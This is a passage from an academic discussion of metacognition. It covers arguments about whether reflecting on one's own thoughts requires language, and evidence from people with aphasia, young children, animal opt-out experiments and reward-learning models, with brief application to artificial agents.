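Bermúdez's restriction is narrower than the phrase "thinking about thoughts" may suggest. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, a chapter of the same book, he denies three abilities to creatures without language: reflecting on whether their beliefs are justified, having certain desires about their own desires, and attributing beliefs to others. But he allows that they can change their beliefs and behaviour when the evidence changes, and that they can explain what others do in a primitive way, by attributing goals and perceptions.

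According to Butterfill's review, Bermúdez thinks that some creatures without language have structured representations and reason about the consequences of their actions. He thinks they lack the logical concepts NOT and EVERY, because using these involves considering whether thoughts are true. He proposes "protonegation" as a substitute for NOT, which applies to a property rather than a whole thought. For example, an ape might represent a place as empty without being able to deny the thought that food is there. Butterfill doubts that negation involves thinking about truth even in humans, since someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about the cat.

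On Bermúdez's view, the dot-sorting agent could learn that its first impressions of medium-density pictures tend to be wrong, look again, and change its answer. But it could not think about its belief that a picture is dense and assess whether its evidence supports that belief. An observer would have trouble telling which of these the agent was doing, because either way it would look twice and press a different button.

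### Learning about one's own mind from other people

Language might also matter for how people acquire metacognition, as distinct from how they exercise it. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) propose in *Knowing Ourselves Together* that people learn explicit metacognition from one another. By "explicit" they mean roughly the slow, reportable kind that Shea and colleagues call system 2 metacognition.

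On their account, a child has to learn three things. She has to distinguish metacognitive feelings from other feelings, so that she does not mistake fear of a bear for uncertainty about whether she saw one. She has to learn what the feelings indicate. And she needs shared ways of expressing them, so that others know how confident she is when she says "I'm sure". Adults help by talking and by playing games. In peek-a-boo, for instance, a child alternates between seeing a face clearly and not seeing it, and hears different words for each.

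Most of the evidence comes from training experiments. People usually take the ease of processing a statement as a sign that it is true. After seeing false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were difficult, they began to take ease as a sign of falsity. In another experiment, people who received feedback about their confidence in a perceptual task also became better calibrated in a memory task, so what they learned was not specific to the first task.

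These studies show that instruction can change how people interpret feelings of confidence. They don't show that someone without instruction would have no explicit metacognition, and Heyes and colleagues don't claim this. They call it an open question whether language is necessary, and they point out that posture, gesture and tone of voice also convey confidence.

If people learn metacognition socially, those with better social skills should tend to have better metacognition, and this link should be much closer in humans than in other species. Heyes and colleagues also think their hypothesis fits with the idea that simple associative learning explains what animals do in metacognition experiments. However, researchers have altered metacognitive sensitivity in rodents and monkeys, without altering performance on the task itself, by inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that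 a separate process evaluates decisions, though Heyes and colleagues reply that the process could be automatic and a product of model-free RL.

This is a much weaker obstacle for artificial agents than the philosophers' arguments. It is a reason to expect that an agent trained alone on one game will not develop explicit metacognition, but not a reason to think the agent couldn't be taught it. Heyes and colleagues note that a teacher can help a learner tell feelings apart by attaching different rewards to them as well as different words, and an RL agent can learn from rewards.

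### Adults who have lost language

Researchers can test whether adults need language while they think by studying people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Kean and colleagues, at MIT and University College London, studied two men, aged 78 and 50, with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

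In the main task, each man saw one list of digits turn into another, such as 5 7 into 7 5 7, and had to work out the rule. For each new list, he wrote down what it should become and then learned whether he was right. The older man solved 19 of 25 rules and the younger 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from the 40 people of similar age in the control group. In a second task, they chose the missing piece of a geometric pattern and scored 25 and 26 out of 30, about two standard deviations above average for their ages.

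Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of 29 healthy adults, most of whom did only some of the tasks. The language areas responded strongly to sentences, but only slightly more strongly to working out a rule than to applying a known one. When people judged arguments of the form "if A then B", these areas were active, as expected during reading, but no more so for difficult arguments than for easy ones.

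Working out a rule by testing guesses resembles evaluating one's beliefs, which Bermúdez thinks only language users can do. The younger man also drew diagrams of some of the rules he had found, including one for reversing the digits. But Bermúdez could say that the men only replaced one failed guess with another, which he accepts that creatures without language can do.

Evidence on how people reason about others' beliefs is harder for Bermúdez to explain, because attributing a belief to someone is thinking about a thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people with severe aphasia can still reason about other minds. Kean and colleagues cite a patient with severely impaired grammar who could reason about false beliefs, including one person's false belief about what another believes. If Bermúdez were right that thinking about thoughts requires sentences,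 this patient should have been unable to do so.

Some researchers doubt that such patients have lost the relevant part of language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes patients who have mainly lost grammar from those who cannot produce meaningful language or match a single word to a picture. The first group did relatively well on the paper's reasoning tests, and the second did badly. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the first group may still have inner speech. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke that damages language areas often also damages neighbouring areas needed for reasoning. On that view, one patient who reasons well without language is more informative than many who have lost both language and reasoning.

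The objection from Baldo and colleagues is a weaker defense of Bermúdez's view than it might seem. He holds that thinking about a thought requires full sentences, because only they reveal how the thought is put together. A patient who keeps single words but cannot use grammar is therefore a good test of his view, even if such a patient is not a good test of the view that words help people reason.

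None of these tasks measured how well the patients' confidence tracked their accuracy. An experimenter could measure this by having patients point to a confident or doubtful face, or place a bet, after each answer, and then calculating meta-d′ from the responses. A normal ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would show that an adult's confidence can track accuracy without working grammar.

Even that result would leave open whether people need language to develop the ability to think about their own thoughts. These patients spoke normally for decades before their illness or injury, and may have acquired the concepts of belief and doubt through conversation. Kean and colleagues make the same reservation about logic. Davidson's position is more awkward. If having a language means being able to use one now, he would have to deny that the most severely affected patients have any beliefs. If having had one in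 the past is enough, he has to explain what the patients have retained and why a creature could not get it some other way.

### Infants and young children

Young children provide evidence from before language is well developed. In 2016 Goupil and colleagues tested 20-month-olds who had to remember where an experimenter had hidden a toy and point to the place. Some of the infants could also ask a parent for help without speaking. They tended to ask when they were likely to choose wrongly, and they did better overall than infants who had to decide alone. This is good evidence that one can monitor one's memory and communicate the result without being able to say "I don't know". It is weaker evidence about a mind without language, since a 20-month-old understands many words and has heard speech every day. Perner's challenge also applies here, since an infant could ask for help simply because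 the situation feels difficult.

Researchers can look for explicit judgements in older children. In the usual test, an experimenter shows a child several toys, then hides one in a box without letting the child see which. Children up to about six often say they know which toy is in the box. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, suspected that children say this because the question comes from an adult who obviously knows the answer. In their version, the experimenter left, and a second adult, who needed to identify the toy to win a sticker, asked the child for help.

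The table shows how often three-year-olds said they did not know, both when they could see the toy and when they could not see it properly.

| Who asked, and what the child saw when ignorant | Could see the toy | Could not see it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Partner who needed help; blurry window | 2% | 81% |
| Partner who needed help; opaque side of the box | 3% | 63% |
| Experimenter who had hidden the toy; opaque side | 5% | 45% |

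Each study had 32 or 33 children. In two earlier experiments with the standard test, the corresponding figures for ignorant children were 22% and 30%. With a partner who needed help, about 90% of the children who admitted ignorance did so at the first question, so they were not just changing their answer because an adult kept asking.

On this evidence, children can explicitly judge that they don't know something well before the age Flavell's account predicts. The evidence only partly supports the idea that metacognition is primarily social. Children did better with a partner who needed help, but the difference between the two studies with an opaque box was not statistically significant. Children also did better in the nonsocial version than in earlier work, so something else about the new procedure must have helped too.

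Bernués and Jorba use evidence from children to argue against the claim that reflection needs inner speech, or talking silently to oneself. Psychologists generally think that inner speech develops at about six or seven. In a 2024 study by Gardier and Geurten, children between two and a half and four and a half did a memory test, pointed to a confident or a doubtful character after each answer, and could ask for a cue when they thought they needed one. If they were reflecting on their answers, they probably did so without inner speech. However, some may have talked aloud, and all of them understood spoken instructions. Bermúdez holds that reflection requires a public language, which these children had. The study is therefore evidence that reflection doesn't need inner speech, but it doesn't show that a child could reflect without any language.

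### Whether the arguments apply to an artificial network

Davidson meant his account of rationality to cover anything, not just animals, though he left open whether computers' origin is the only thing that prevents them from being rational. He says an ignorant observer might explain a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, but he thinks a better explanation is that the people who built it wanted to destroy aeroplanes. Explaining behaviour by the designers' aims works less well for an agent that has learned by self-play. The designers of the Generals.io agent wanted it to win, but they had no beliefs about most of the positions it would face, so their beliefs cannot explain its particular moves.

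Davidson could still say that the agent's behaviour is too narrow to justify attributing beliefs to it. He thinks a believer must communicate with others, so if his premises were true, no network without language could have beliefs, however good its internal representations were.

Bermúdez's argument depends on whether a thought's vehicle is accessible, and networks differ from animals in this respect. If engineers built an error-predicting probe into the dot-sorting agent, the list of numbers the probe reads would be a vehicle that another part of the system can use. The list would count as accessible if accessibility means only that other processes can use it, though nobody knows whether it would be accessible to consciousness. Bermúdez excluded the brain's inner code because people cannot introspect it. That reason does not apply to networks, because an engineer can connect almost any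 part of a network to any other.

The requirement to reveal structure is harder to meet. A list of 512 numbers doesn't show its parts the way a sentence shows its words, but a component trained to read the list might recover them, much as Bermúdez thinks unconscious processes recover the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Some agents also have vehicles with obvious structure. AlphaZero's search generates lines of play with estimated values, and a further process could compare two lines and extend the one the search had examined less thoroughly. Researchers can inspect such vehicles directly, unlike whatever carries an ape's thoughts.

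Lurz's distinction between thoughts and vehicles also limits what this shows. Each layer of an ordinary image classifier after the first takes the previous layer's output as input, and uses it only to classify the picture. For a network to think about one of its thoughts, the part that receives the vehicle would have to treat it as the agent's own, possibly mistaken, view of the picture. Bermúdez's argument does not rule this out, but a network can have access to its internal activity without doing it.

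*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that language models can reason entirely in their internal states, without producing any text. But like adults with aphasia, these models learned language first, so neither case shows whether a mind that never had language could reason without words.

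## Tests in which animals may decline a hard question

Psychologists study animals for evidence about minds that never had language, because people with aphasia once had it and 20-month-olds have heard it every day. They first tried the opt-out test, in which the subject may decline a hard trial.

### The procedure

Experimenters can also give a macaque the network's task of sorting dots into sparse and dense. A box of dots appears on a touchscreen, and the monkey touches one symbol for sparse or another for dense. A correct answer earns a food pellet, while a wrong one earns nothing and starts a *time-out*, during which the screen stays blank and the monkey can't earn food. The experimenters start with pictures that are easy to tell apart, then add pictures closer to the boundary between sparse and dense until the monkey makes many mistakes.

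After that, the experimenter introduces a third symbol, which lets the monkey decline the trial. Depending on the experiment, a monkey that declines may get a smaller or less tasty reward, an easy trial that it is almost sure to get right, or just the next trial without a time-out. On some trials, known as *forced trials*, the third symbol is missing and the monkey has to answer.

Whether declining is worthwhile depends on these payoffs. Let R be the reward for a correct answer, s the reward for declining, c the cost of a time-out in the same units, and p the monkey's chance of being right. Answering is worth pR − (1 − p)c on average, so declining pays when

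p < (s + c)/(R + c)

If a correct answer earns two pellets, declining earns one and errors bring no time-out, a monkey that wants the most food should decline only when its chance of being right is below 0.5. A monkey that guesses between two symbols is right half the time, so it gains nothing by declining. If errors also bring a time-out that is as unwelcome as losing a pellet, the threshold rises to 0.67. An animal that never declines may therefore be unable to monitor its uncertainty, or it may have little to gain by acting on it.

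### The two criteria

Researchers check whether the animal declines more often as trials get harder, and whether it is more accurate on trials it chose to take than on forced trials. They expect the accuracy difference because forced trials include some that the animal would have declined if it could. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls this difference "accuracy divergence" and expects it to be largest on difficult trials.

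The first criterion is easy to meet without any self-monitoring. A monkey could learn that pictures of medium density seldom lead to food and decline a fixed share of them. The second criterion is stronger because it concerns differences between trials that look equally hard. Suppose a monkey faces 100 pictures of the same density, just to one side of the boundary. On 60 of them it gets a fairly good impression of the dots and would answer 50 correctly. On the other 40 it can only guess and would answer 20 correctly. If it has to answer all 100, its accuracy is 70%. If it declines the 40 it would guess on, its accuracy on the rest is 50 out of 60, or 83%. If it uses only density to decide and declines any 40, its accuracy stays at about 70%, because it declines good and bad trials in the same proportion.

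This holds only if the researcher compares trials of equal difficulty. If the test also includes 100 easy pictures, on which the monkey is right 95% of the time and never declines, the monkey that goes by density gets about 86% of its chosen trials right, against 82.5% when forced. The gap appears only because its chosen trials contain fewer hard pictures. So a gap in overall accuracy is much weaker evidence than a gap at each level of difficulty. Even a gap at each level isn't decisive, since Crystal reports that simulations without any metacognitive process can reproduce both patterns.

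### A dolphin and two macaques

David Smith and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 1995, with a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. Hampton describes the design in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower (1,200 to 2,099 Hz). Once the dolphin had learned this, the experimenters added a third paddle that replaced the trial with an easy one, a 1,200 Hz tone. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

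The result clearly meets the first criterion, but Hampton lists several ways the dolphin could have done this with public cues, which an onlooker could also use. It might have learned which range of tones tended to go unrewarded. It also hesitated visibly near the threshold, and could have used its own hesitation as a signal to press the third paddle. Because all three paddles were available at once, a dolphin with no strong inclination towards either answer might have pressed the third by default, which Hampton calls *response competition*. He makes the same criticisms of the early macaque experiments with sparse and dense pictures, which had much the same design.

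In 1998, Smith's group published a memory experiment that removes the first of these cues. Two macaques, Abel and Baker, saw four shapes one after another, drawn at random from a set of 101. A single shape then appeared, and the monkey could indicate whether the shape had been in the list or decline to answer. Like people, the monkeys remembered the first and last shapes best, and they declined more often when the shape came from the middle of the list. The shape's appearance did not reveal its position in the list, so the monkeys could not have learned to avoid certain shapes.

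However, both monkeys declined most often when the shape had not been in the list. These trials were difficult for Abel, so declining made sense. Baker usually got them right, so he was giving up trials he would have passed. Hampton suggests that Baker may have been slow to answer on these trials and based his choice on that slowness rather than on his memory. Someone could check this in the response times.

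### Choosing before the test appears

Hampton's own experiment with macaques, published in 2001, makes both hesitation and response competition unlikely explanations by having the monkeys choose before they see the test. Crystal writes that it came to be considered the gold standard. Each trial went as follows:

1. The monkey saw a picture to remember.
2. The screen went without the picture for a delay. Hampton had lengthened this delay in training until the monkeys' accuracy was somewhere between chance and perfect.
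3. Two symbols appeared, one for taking the memory test and one for declining it. On forced trials only the first appeared.
4. If the monkey took the test, it saw the original picture among three others. Choosing correctly earned a peanut, and choosing wrongly earned nothing. If it declined, it got a food it liked less.

The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they were forced to take. They chose before seeing the test, so they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over it or weighing declining against the answers on display. The pictures were also new each day, so the monkeys could not have learned which ones to avoid.

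Hampton then showed no picture in the first step of occasional trials, so the monkeys had nothing to remember. They overwhelmingly declined these tests, and Foote (2010) notes in *Play It Again* that they did so from the first session. They had not yet had a chance to learn that such trials go badly, but a monkey that based its choice on its memory would find none and decline without further training. In another experiment, the monkeys declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

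By elimination, Hampton thinks the monkeys probably responded to the strength or absence of a memory, which is a private cue. He allows that a monkey might instead recognise from its posture or general arousal whether it is attentive, and take the test when it is. This would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture triggers the attentive state, which is possible but seems contrived to fit the results. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the brain disrupted a macaque's memory, and the animal still declined tests appropriately, which is hard to explain by anything on the screen.

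Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, extended the method to a more complicated kind of memory. Six macaques saw five photographs in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000, then had to pick which of two had come first. A correct choice earned two pellets, an error led to a time-out, and declining earned one pellet. On a third of the trials, they could not decline. The monkeys were least accurate, and declined most often, when the two photographs had been close together in the list. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced ones.

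Templer and colleagues report this advantage for all trials together, which is the weaker comparison. This matters less here than with dots, because a monkey couldn't tell from the two photographs alone how far apart they were in the list, and had to use its memory of the list in some way to know that a test was difficult. The monkeys took slightly longer to decline than to accept (1.57 seconds against 1.37), but their choice times did not vary with the distance between the photographs, so slowness can't explain why they declined the harder tests.

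In this experiment the monkeys could see the photographs while deciding, but touching a photograph had no effect until they accepted the test. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe another memory experiment, in which Brown and colleagues found that macaques were less accurate when they decided before seeing the test than with the test in view. Seeing the test probably gives them extra information, such as whether any of the pictures looks familiar. A monkey that uses this information may still be monitoring its memory, but the experimenter has more other explanations to rule out.

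Great apes have had more trouble deciding before a memory test whether to take it. Subias and colleagues also describe experiments in which orangutans and gorillas could look for two grapes under one of several cups or take one grape from a safe cup. Both species tended to take the safe cup when they lacked the information to find the grapes. But when the safe cup was offered before the memory test, only one orangutan and one gorilla avoided the tests they were likely to fail. The others may have relied on simpler cues, such as those Hampton raises about the dolphin.

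### Rats and the price of declining

In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's design for rats. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (up to 3.62 seconds) or long (at least 4.42). Before the levers for answering appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one of two lit holes. One hole led to the test, where a correct answer earned six pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. The other gave three pellets and ended the trial. On a third of trials only the test hole was lit.

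The rats declined more often as the noises approached the middle of the range. Their accuracy also fell towards the middle, and fell further on forced tests than on chosen ones, so the results met both criteria. This was the first such evidence from an animal that is neither a primate nor a dolphin and that neuroscientists can study easily.

The results come from only three of the eight rats Foote and Crystal started with. The other five took the test 97.8% of the time. *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), a critical blog post, points out that these five were behaving sensibly. With six pellets for a correct answer, three for declining and no time-out, the threshold in the formula above is 0.5. A rat that chooses a lever at random averages three pellets, the same as it gets for declining, so any knowledge makes the test the better choice.

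The three rats that declined were therefore giving up food whenever they had some idea of the answer. They may have disliked uncertain outcomes, which would fit with their having some information about their chances. One of them is harder to explain this way. According to *metacognition in the rat*, the version of the same critique on the forum LessWrong, this rat got more than 95% of easy forced tests right but declined at least half of the easy tests when it could. At that accuracy, it lost nearly three pellets on average each time it declined. The post suggests that rats simply classed some noises as "medium" and chose the other hole in response.

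Crystal no longer thinks the rat data establish metacognition. He and Foote had planned to test whether the rats would immediately use the decline option correctly in new tasks, as macaques had done. But when other researchers showed that simple models could produce the same results, he concluded that the field needed tests those models would fail.

### Why capuchins seldom decline

Capuchin monkeys learn laboratory tasks well but make little use of the option to decline. In a memory experiment with two capuchins, both declined more often after longer delays, but they still accepted many tests they were likely to fail. Only one was more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take.

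In a 2009 experiment, Michael Beran and colleagues gave capuchins two versions of the dot task. In one, the monkeys could classify pictures as sparse, medium or dense, and they used the "medium" response well. In the other, the third response let them decline a picture, and they rarely used it, even when mistakes brought penalties. Subias and colleagues see this as evidence that macaques that decline pictures near the boundary are probably not just classifying them as medium. If declining were only that, capuchins should have found it easy.

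That argument would be more persuasive if the two responses had earned the same reward. "Medium" earned food when it was correct, whereas declining never did. A capuchin could have understood both responses equally well and preferred the one that sometimes led to food. If declining only lets the animal escape a time-out, s is 0, and declining is better than guessing between two answers only if avoiding a time-out is worth more than a correct answer.

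Beran and colleagues later raised the number of possible answers to six, which cut the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to one in six. Declining then beats guessing if a time-out is more than a fifth as bad as a correct answer is good. The capuchins declined more often with six answers than with two, mainly when they were likely to fail, though still fairly rarely. Their earlier reluctance to decline therefore seems to have come at least partly from a tolerance for risk. The two-answer tests were a poor way to measure how well capuchins monitor their uncertainty, but the new result doesn't show that they do so as well as macaques.

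### Pigeons, crows and jays

The evidence from birds is less consistent. In 1999 Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth reported possible signs of metacognition in pigeons that could see the memory test while deciding whether to take it. The signs disappeared when the pigeons had to decide beforehand, and a later study from Shettleworth's laboratory cast further doubt on the original result. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* notes that these early pigeon studies used only three birds, and that later ones with different tasks were more successful. Pigeons, bantam chickens and large-billed crows have shown some ability to judge an answer they have already given, but they failed when they had to judge their memory before a test.

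Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, tested a species that hides food and has to find it again. Seven jays watched an experimenter put their favourite food, usually a waxworm, under one of two red cups and then shuffle the cups. On easy trials the cups moved once, and on hard trials three or four times. The bird could then lift either one red cup or a blue cup that always held its second-favourite food. Each jay did 88 trials, half of them hard.

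| Jay | Declined, easy trials | Declined, hard trials | Correct when it took a hard trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 6.8% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Jaylo | 38.3% | 75% | 81.8% |
| Poe | 16.4% | 70.6% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7.0% | 43.2% | 64% |
| Stuka | 10.7% | 37.3% | 34.1% |
| Homer | 15.9% | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| Godot | 11.5% | 13.6% | 39.5% |

Loconsole and colleagues emphasise Dolci, Jaylo and Poe, the only birds that declined hard trials significantly more than half the time. That threshold is odd, since the first criterion only requires an animal to decline more often as trials get harder. Chinook declined hard trials six times as often as easy ones, and Stuka more than three times as often. By that criterion, six of the seven birds behaved at least roughly as metacognition predicts. The exception was Godot, who accepted nearly every trial.

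The experiment falls short on the second criterion. The blue cup was present on every trial, so there were no forced trials to compare with the chosen ones. Loconsole and colleagues argue that if the three birds had been declining because of the number or duration of the shuffles, they would have been at chance on the hard trials they did take. This doesn't follow, because a jay that was good at following the cups but had come to dislike long shuffles would also decline most hard trials and do well on the rest. The numbers are also small. Dolci took only about 12 hard trials and got 10 right. Removing the blue cup on a third of the trials would show whether these birds were choosing the trials they could win or were just better at the task.

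Loconsole and colleagues suggest that differences in boldness, self-control or hunger may have made some birds more willing to gamble, so a bird that seldom declines is not necessarily worse at monitoring itself. People also vary in how often they decline, and some never do.

### What the review of primates settles

According to Subias and colleagues, researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes. They find the evidence for capuchins unclear. They rate each species' record, giving a "high" rating only for success in several kinds of test with suitable controls. Chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques get this rating. Bonobos, Japanese and lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons and capuchins get "moderate", and three species of lemur get "low", based on a single study.

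The opt-out test contributed less to these ratings than its prominence suggests. Of the 12 species in the review, only orangutans, gorillas, rhesus macaques and capuchins have taken it. The evidence for the other eight comes mostly from experiments in which animals can look for missing information before choosing. Rhesus macaques have by far the strongest opt-out record, but many of them had years of computerised training, whereas apes usually get few trials and little practice. This difference makes it risky to rank species by their performance.

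The agreement is also limited, because Subias and colleagues say researchers still dispute whether the processes found in apes and macaques count as metacognition. Five years earlier, Crystal had warned against trying to resolve the controversy by declaring a consensus. He thought researchers first needed an explicit model of metacognition that predicts something the simpler models do not.

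## Whether reward learning alone explains declining

Most of the simpler models Crystal had in mind are associative, meaning that they explain behaviour by learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards. A hypothetical example shows how much an agent can do with these links alone.

### An agent that only averages its rewards

Suppose the dot-sorting agent has three buttons, for sparse, dense and decline. Let s be a picture's density, measured so that the boundary between sparse and dense is 0 and dense pictures have positive values. The agent gets only a noisy reading x, which is s plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The pictures cover a wide range of densities evenly.

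When x is positive, dense is the better answer, and when x is negative, sparse is. The agent's chance of being right is then

p = Φ(|x|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. A reading on the boundary gives p = 0.5, and a reading one σ away gives 0.84.

The agent gains 1 for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. If p is the probability that its answer is right, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average. Declining is therefore better when p is below 0.75, which happens when |x| is below about 0.67σ. An agent that could calculate p would only have to compare it with 0.75 to decide whether to answer.

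A model-free agent can arrive at the same rule without calculating p. It sorts its readings into narrow bins and keeps an average reward, Q, for each button in each bin. After every trial it moves the average for the button it pressed a small step α towards the reward r that it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The agent tries all the buttons at first, and later presses the one with the highest average reward. For readings of about 0.5σ, the average for "dense" settles near −0.23, because that answer is right 69% of the time. The average for "sparse" settles near −1.77, and declining always gives 0, so the agent declines. For readings of about 1σ, the average for "dense" settles near +0.37, so it answers. It ends up declining when |x| is below 0.67σ, like an agent that knows its chances of being right.

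This agent meets both usual criteria for metacognition, including the stricter version of the second, which compares chosen and forced trials of the same difficulty.

| Picture's true distance from the boundary | Declines when it can | Right when forced to answer | Right when it chooses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 45% | 69% | 78% |
| 1σ | 33% | 84% | 93% |
| 2σ | 9% | 98% | 99.6% |

Two pictures of the same density can produce different readings. The agent declines when the reading falls near the boundary, where it would most often have been wrong. An onlooker who knew the density but not the reading could not tell which trials these were. So the agent uses private information, although it does not represent its chance of being right.

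The agent's averages combine the chance of an error with the penalty for one. Anyone who knew the payoffs could recover p from them as (Q + 3)/4, and might therefore call them a kind of confidence, but the agent never does this calculation. This would affect its behavior if the penalty fell from 3 to 1. Answering would then be worth 2p − 1, which is never below 0, so the agent would have no reason to decline. An agent that kept p separate from the payoffs could stop declining once it had made a few errors on easier pictures and learned that the penalty was smaller. The agent that only averages rewards would go on declining near the boundary. It might never stop, because a declined trial gives it no information about what answering would have earned.

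### Models of real animals

*Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) applied much the same idea to real experiments. In its behavioural economic model, an animal has a noisy impression of the stimulus and makes whichever response has the highest expected payoff for that impression. The paper calculates the payoffs from probabilities instead of simulating the learning trial by trial, but an animal that averaged its rewards for long enough would arrive at the same values.

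Jozefowiez and colleagues tested the model on Foote and Crystal's rats. It failed at first because it implied that the rats had no reason to decline with the rewards on offer. The researchers then added risk aversion, the preference many animals show for a fixed amount of food over a variable amount with the same average. In the revised model, A pellets have a subjective value of Aᶜ, with c below 1 for a risk-averse animal. The model fitted the rats' choices best with c = 0.46. The six pellets for a correct answer are then worth only about 1.4 times as much as the three for declining, so declining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 0.73.

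The revised model meets both criteria, but it predicts that the rats should be more accurate on chosen tests at every duration, whereas they were more accurate only on the hardest ones. It also predicts that they should decline easy tests less often than they did. Jozefowiez and colleagues consider these failures irrelevant because they only set out to show that an animal could meet the criteria without metacognition. The model does show that, but it is less convincing as an account of what these rats did, because the value of c came from the same choices that the model was meant to explain.

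Memory tests required another change. Jozefowiez and colleagues treat a fading memory as an impression that gets noisier with time. In their first simulation, the animal declined more often as the delay grew and then less often, whereas monkeys keep declining more as delays get longer. The simulated animal declined when its impression fell between two fixed limits. After a long delay, the impression was so noisy that it often fell outside them, so the animal answered. The simulation matched the monkeys once the animal could also take account of how much time had passed and learn separate payoffs for each delay.

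There is some evidence that animals use the length of the delay. One of Hampton's macaques declined more often after long delays but was no more accurate on the tests it chose to take, as expected if it relied only on elapsed time. Elapsed time is a weaker explanation for why Hampton's monkeys declined when no picture had appeared, though perhaps they treated the time since the previous trial's picture as a very long delay.

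### Hampton's four classes of mechanism

Elapsed time is a public cue, because an observer with a stopwatch could use it as well as the monkey. Hampton illustrates the difference between public and private cues with two questions a psychologist might be asked. If a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, she has to search her memory, which nobody else can do for her. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can judge from her training and what six-year-olds tend to ask, and the friend could do that about as well.

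Hampton sorts the possible explanations of successful declining into four classes.

| Mechanism | What leads the animal to decline | How an experimenter can exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cue association | A feature of the stimulus or surroundings that has gone with low reward, such as a certain density, a long delay or a distracting noise | Change the stimuli or conditions and see whether the animal still declines correctly at once |
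| Behavioural cue association | The animal's own hesitation or slowness | Have it choose before the test appears |
| Response competition | The lack of a strong pull towards either answer, which leaves declining as the default | Offer the choice before or after the test, but not during it |
| Introspection | A private state, such as uncertainty or a weak memory | No direct control; researchers infer it when they have excluded the other three |

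No single control is enough to rule out reward learning. Foote and Crystal's rats chose whether to take the test before the levers appeared, which makes hesitation an unlikely explanation and excludes response competition. But the rats never had to classify a new range of sounds, so they could have learned to decline the test after sounds of certain durations. In other experiments, monkeys answered and then bet on their answer. This also excludes response competition, but a monkey could still bet less after taking a long time to answer.

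Hampton uses "introspection" for processes that range from simple to sophisticated. He suggests that a monkey might detect only that a memory is present, without knowing its content, or it might retrieve an image and judge how vivid it is. It might even try to recall the moment when it saw the picture. All of these processes would lead the monkey to decline the same tests.

The fourth class is compatible with learning by association. Hampton sees no reason to expect associations with private states to follow different rules from associations with lights or sounds. If x in the invented example were the strength of a memory instead of the density of a picture, the agent would learn from its rewards to decline when its memory was weak. Its behaviour would then count as introspective on Hampton's scheme because it responds to a private state, even though it learned that response by association.

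Much of the dispute between Smith's group and its critics comes from treating these two questions as one. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) describe an experiment in which macaques judged whether two rectangles of dots were equally dense. The experimenters varied the densities so that no particular density indicated a difficult trial. The monkeys still declined trials when the rectangles were hard to tell apart, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of people doing the same task. Smith and colleagues conclude that a low-level feature of the stimulus cannot have prompted the monkeys to decline.

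That conclusion seems right for the density of a single rectangle. A critic can reply that the difference between two densities is also a stimulus, and that an agent that averages its rewards could use that difference as its reading. Smith and colleagues expect this reply and think it makes the idea of a stimulus useless. If an animal could report uncertainty about whether a proof of God's existence was circular, they say, nobody would call its report a response to a stimulus. But an animal that could assess something so abstract might still have learned from rewards to decline in such cases.

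### Declining that earns nothing

In many experiments, including Hampton's, the animal gets food for declining. Smith's group worried that this could make declining attractive regardless of what the animal knew. They and others therefore ran experiments in which declining leads only to the next trial, and macaques still declined difficult trials.

This control answers the worry but isn't evidence against reward learning in general. In the worked example, declining earns a reward of 0, and the agent still learns to do it because answering near the boundary loses reward on average. A monkey that dislikes time-outs could learn to decline for the same reason.

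Jozefowiez and colleagues are puzzled by the demand that animals decline tests without being rewarded for it. Suppose a test pays 100 dollars for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and declining also pays nothing. Someone who knew she didn't know the answer should still take the test, since she has nothing to lose. They conclude that payoffs explain why an animal declines at all, while the dispute is about what information it uses to decide when to decline. That seems correct, and it means researchers can't settle the dispute either by rewarding the decline response or by leaving it unrewarded.

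### Feedback at the end of a block

A stronger control makes it hard for the animal to learn which responses earned which rewards. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues had macaques sort pictures into sparse and dense for a block of trials before giving them any feedback. At the end of the block, a monkey received all the rewards it had earned, followed by all its time-outs, so the order of the feedback didn't show which answers had been right.

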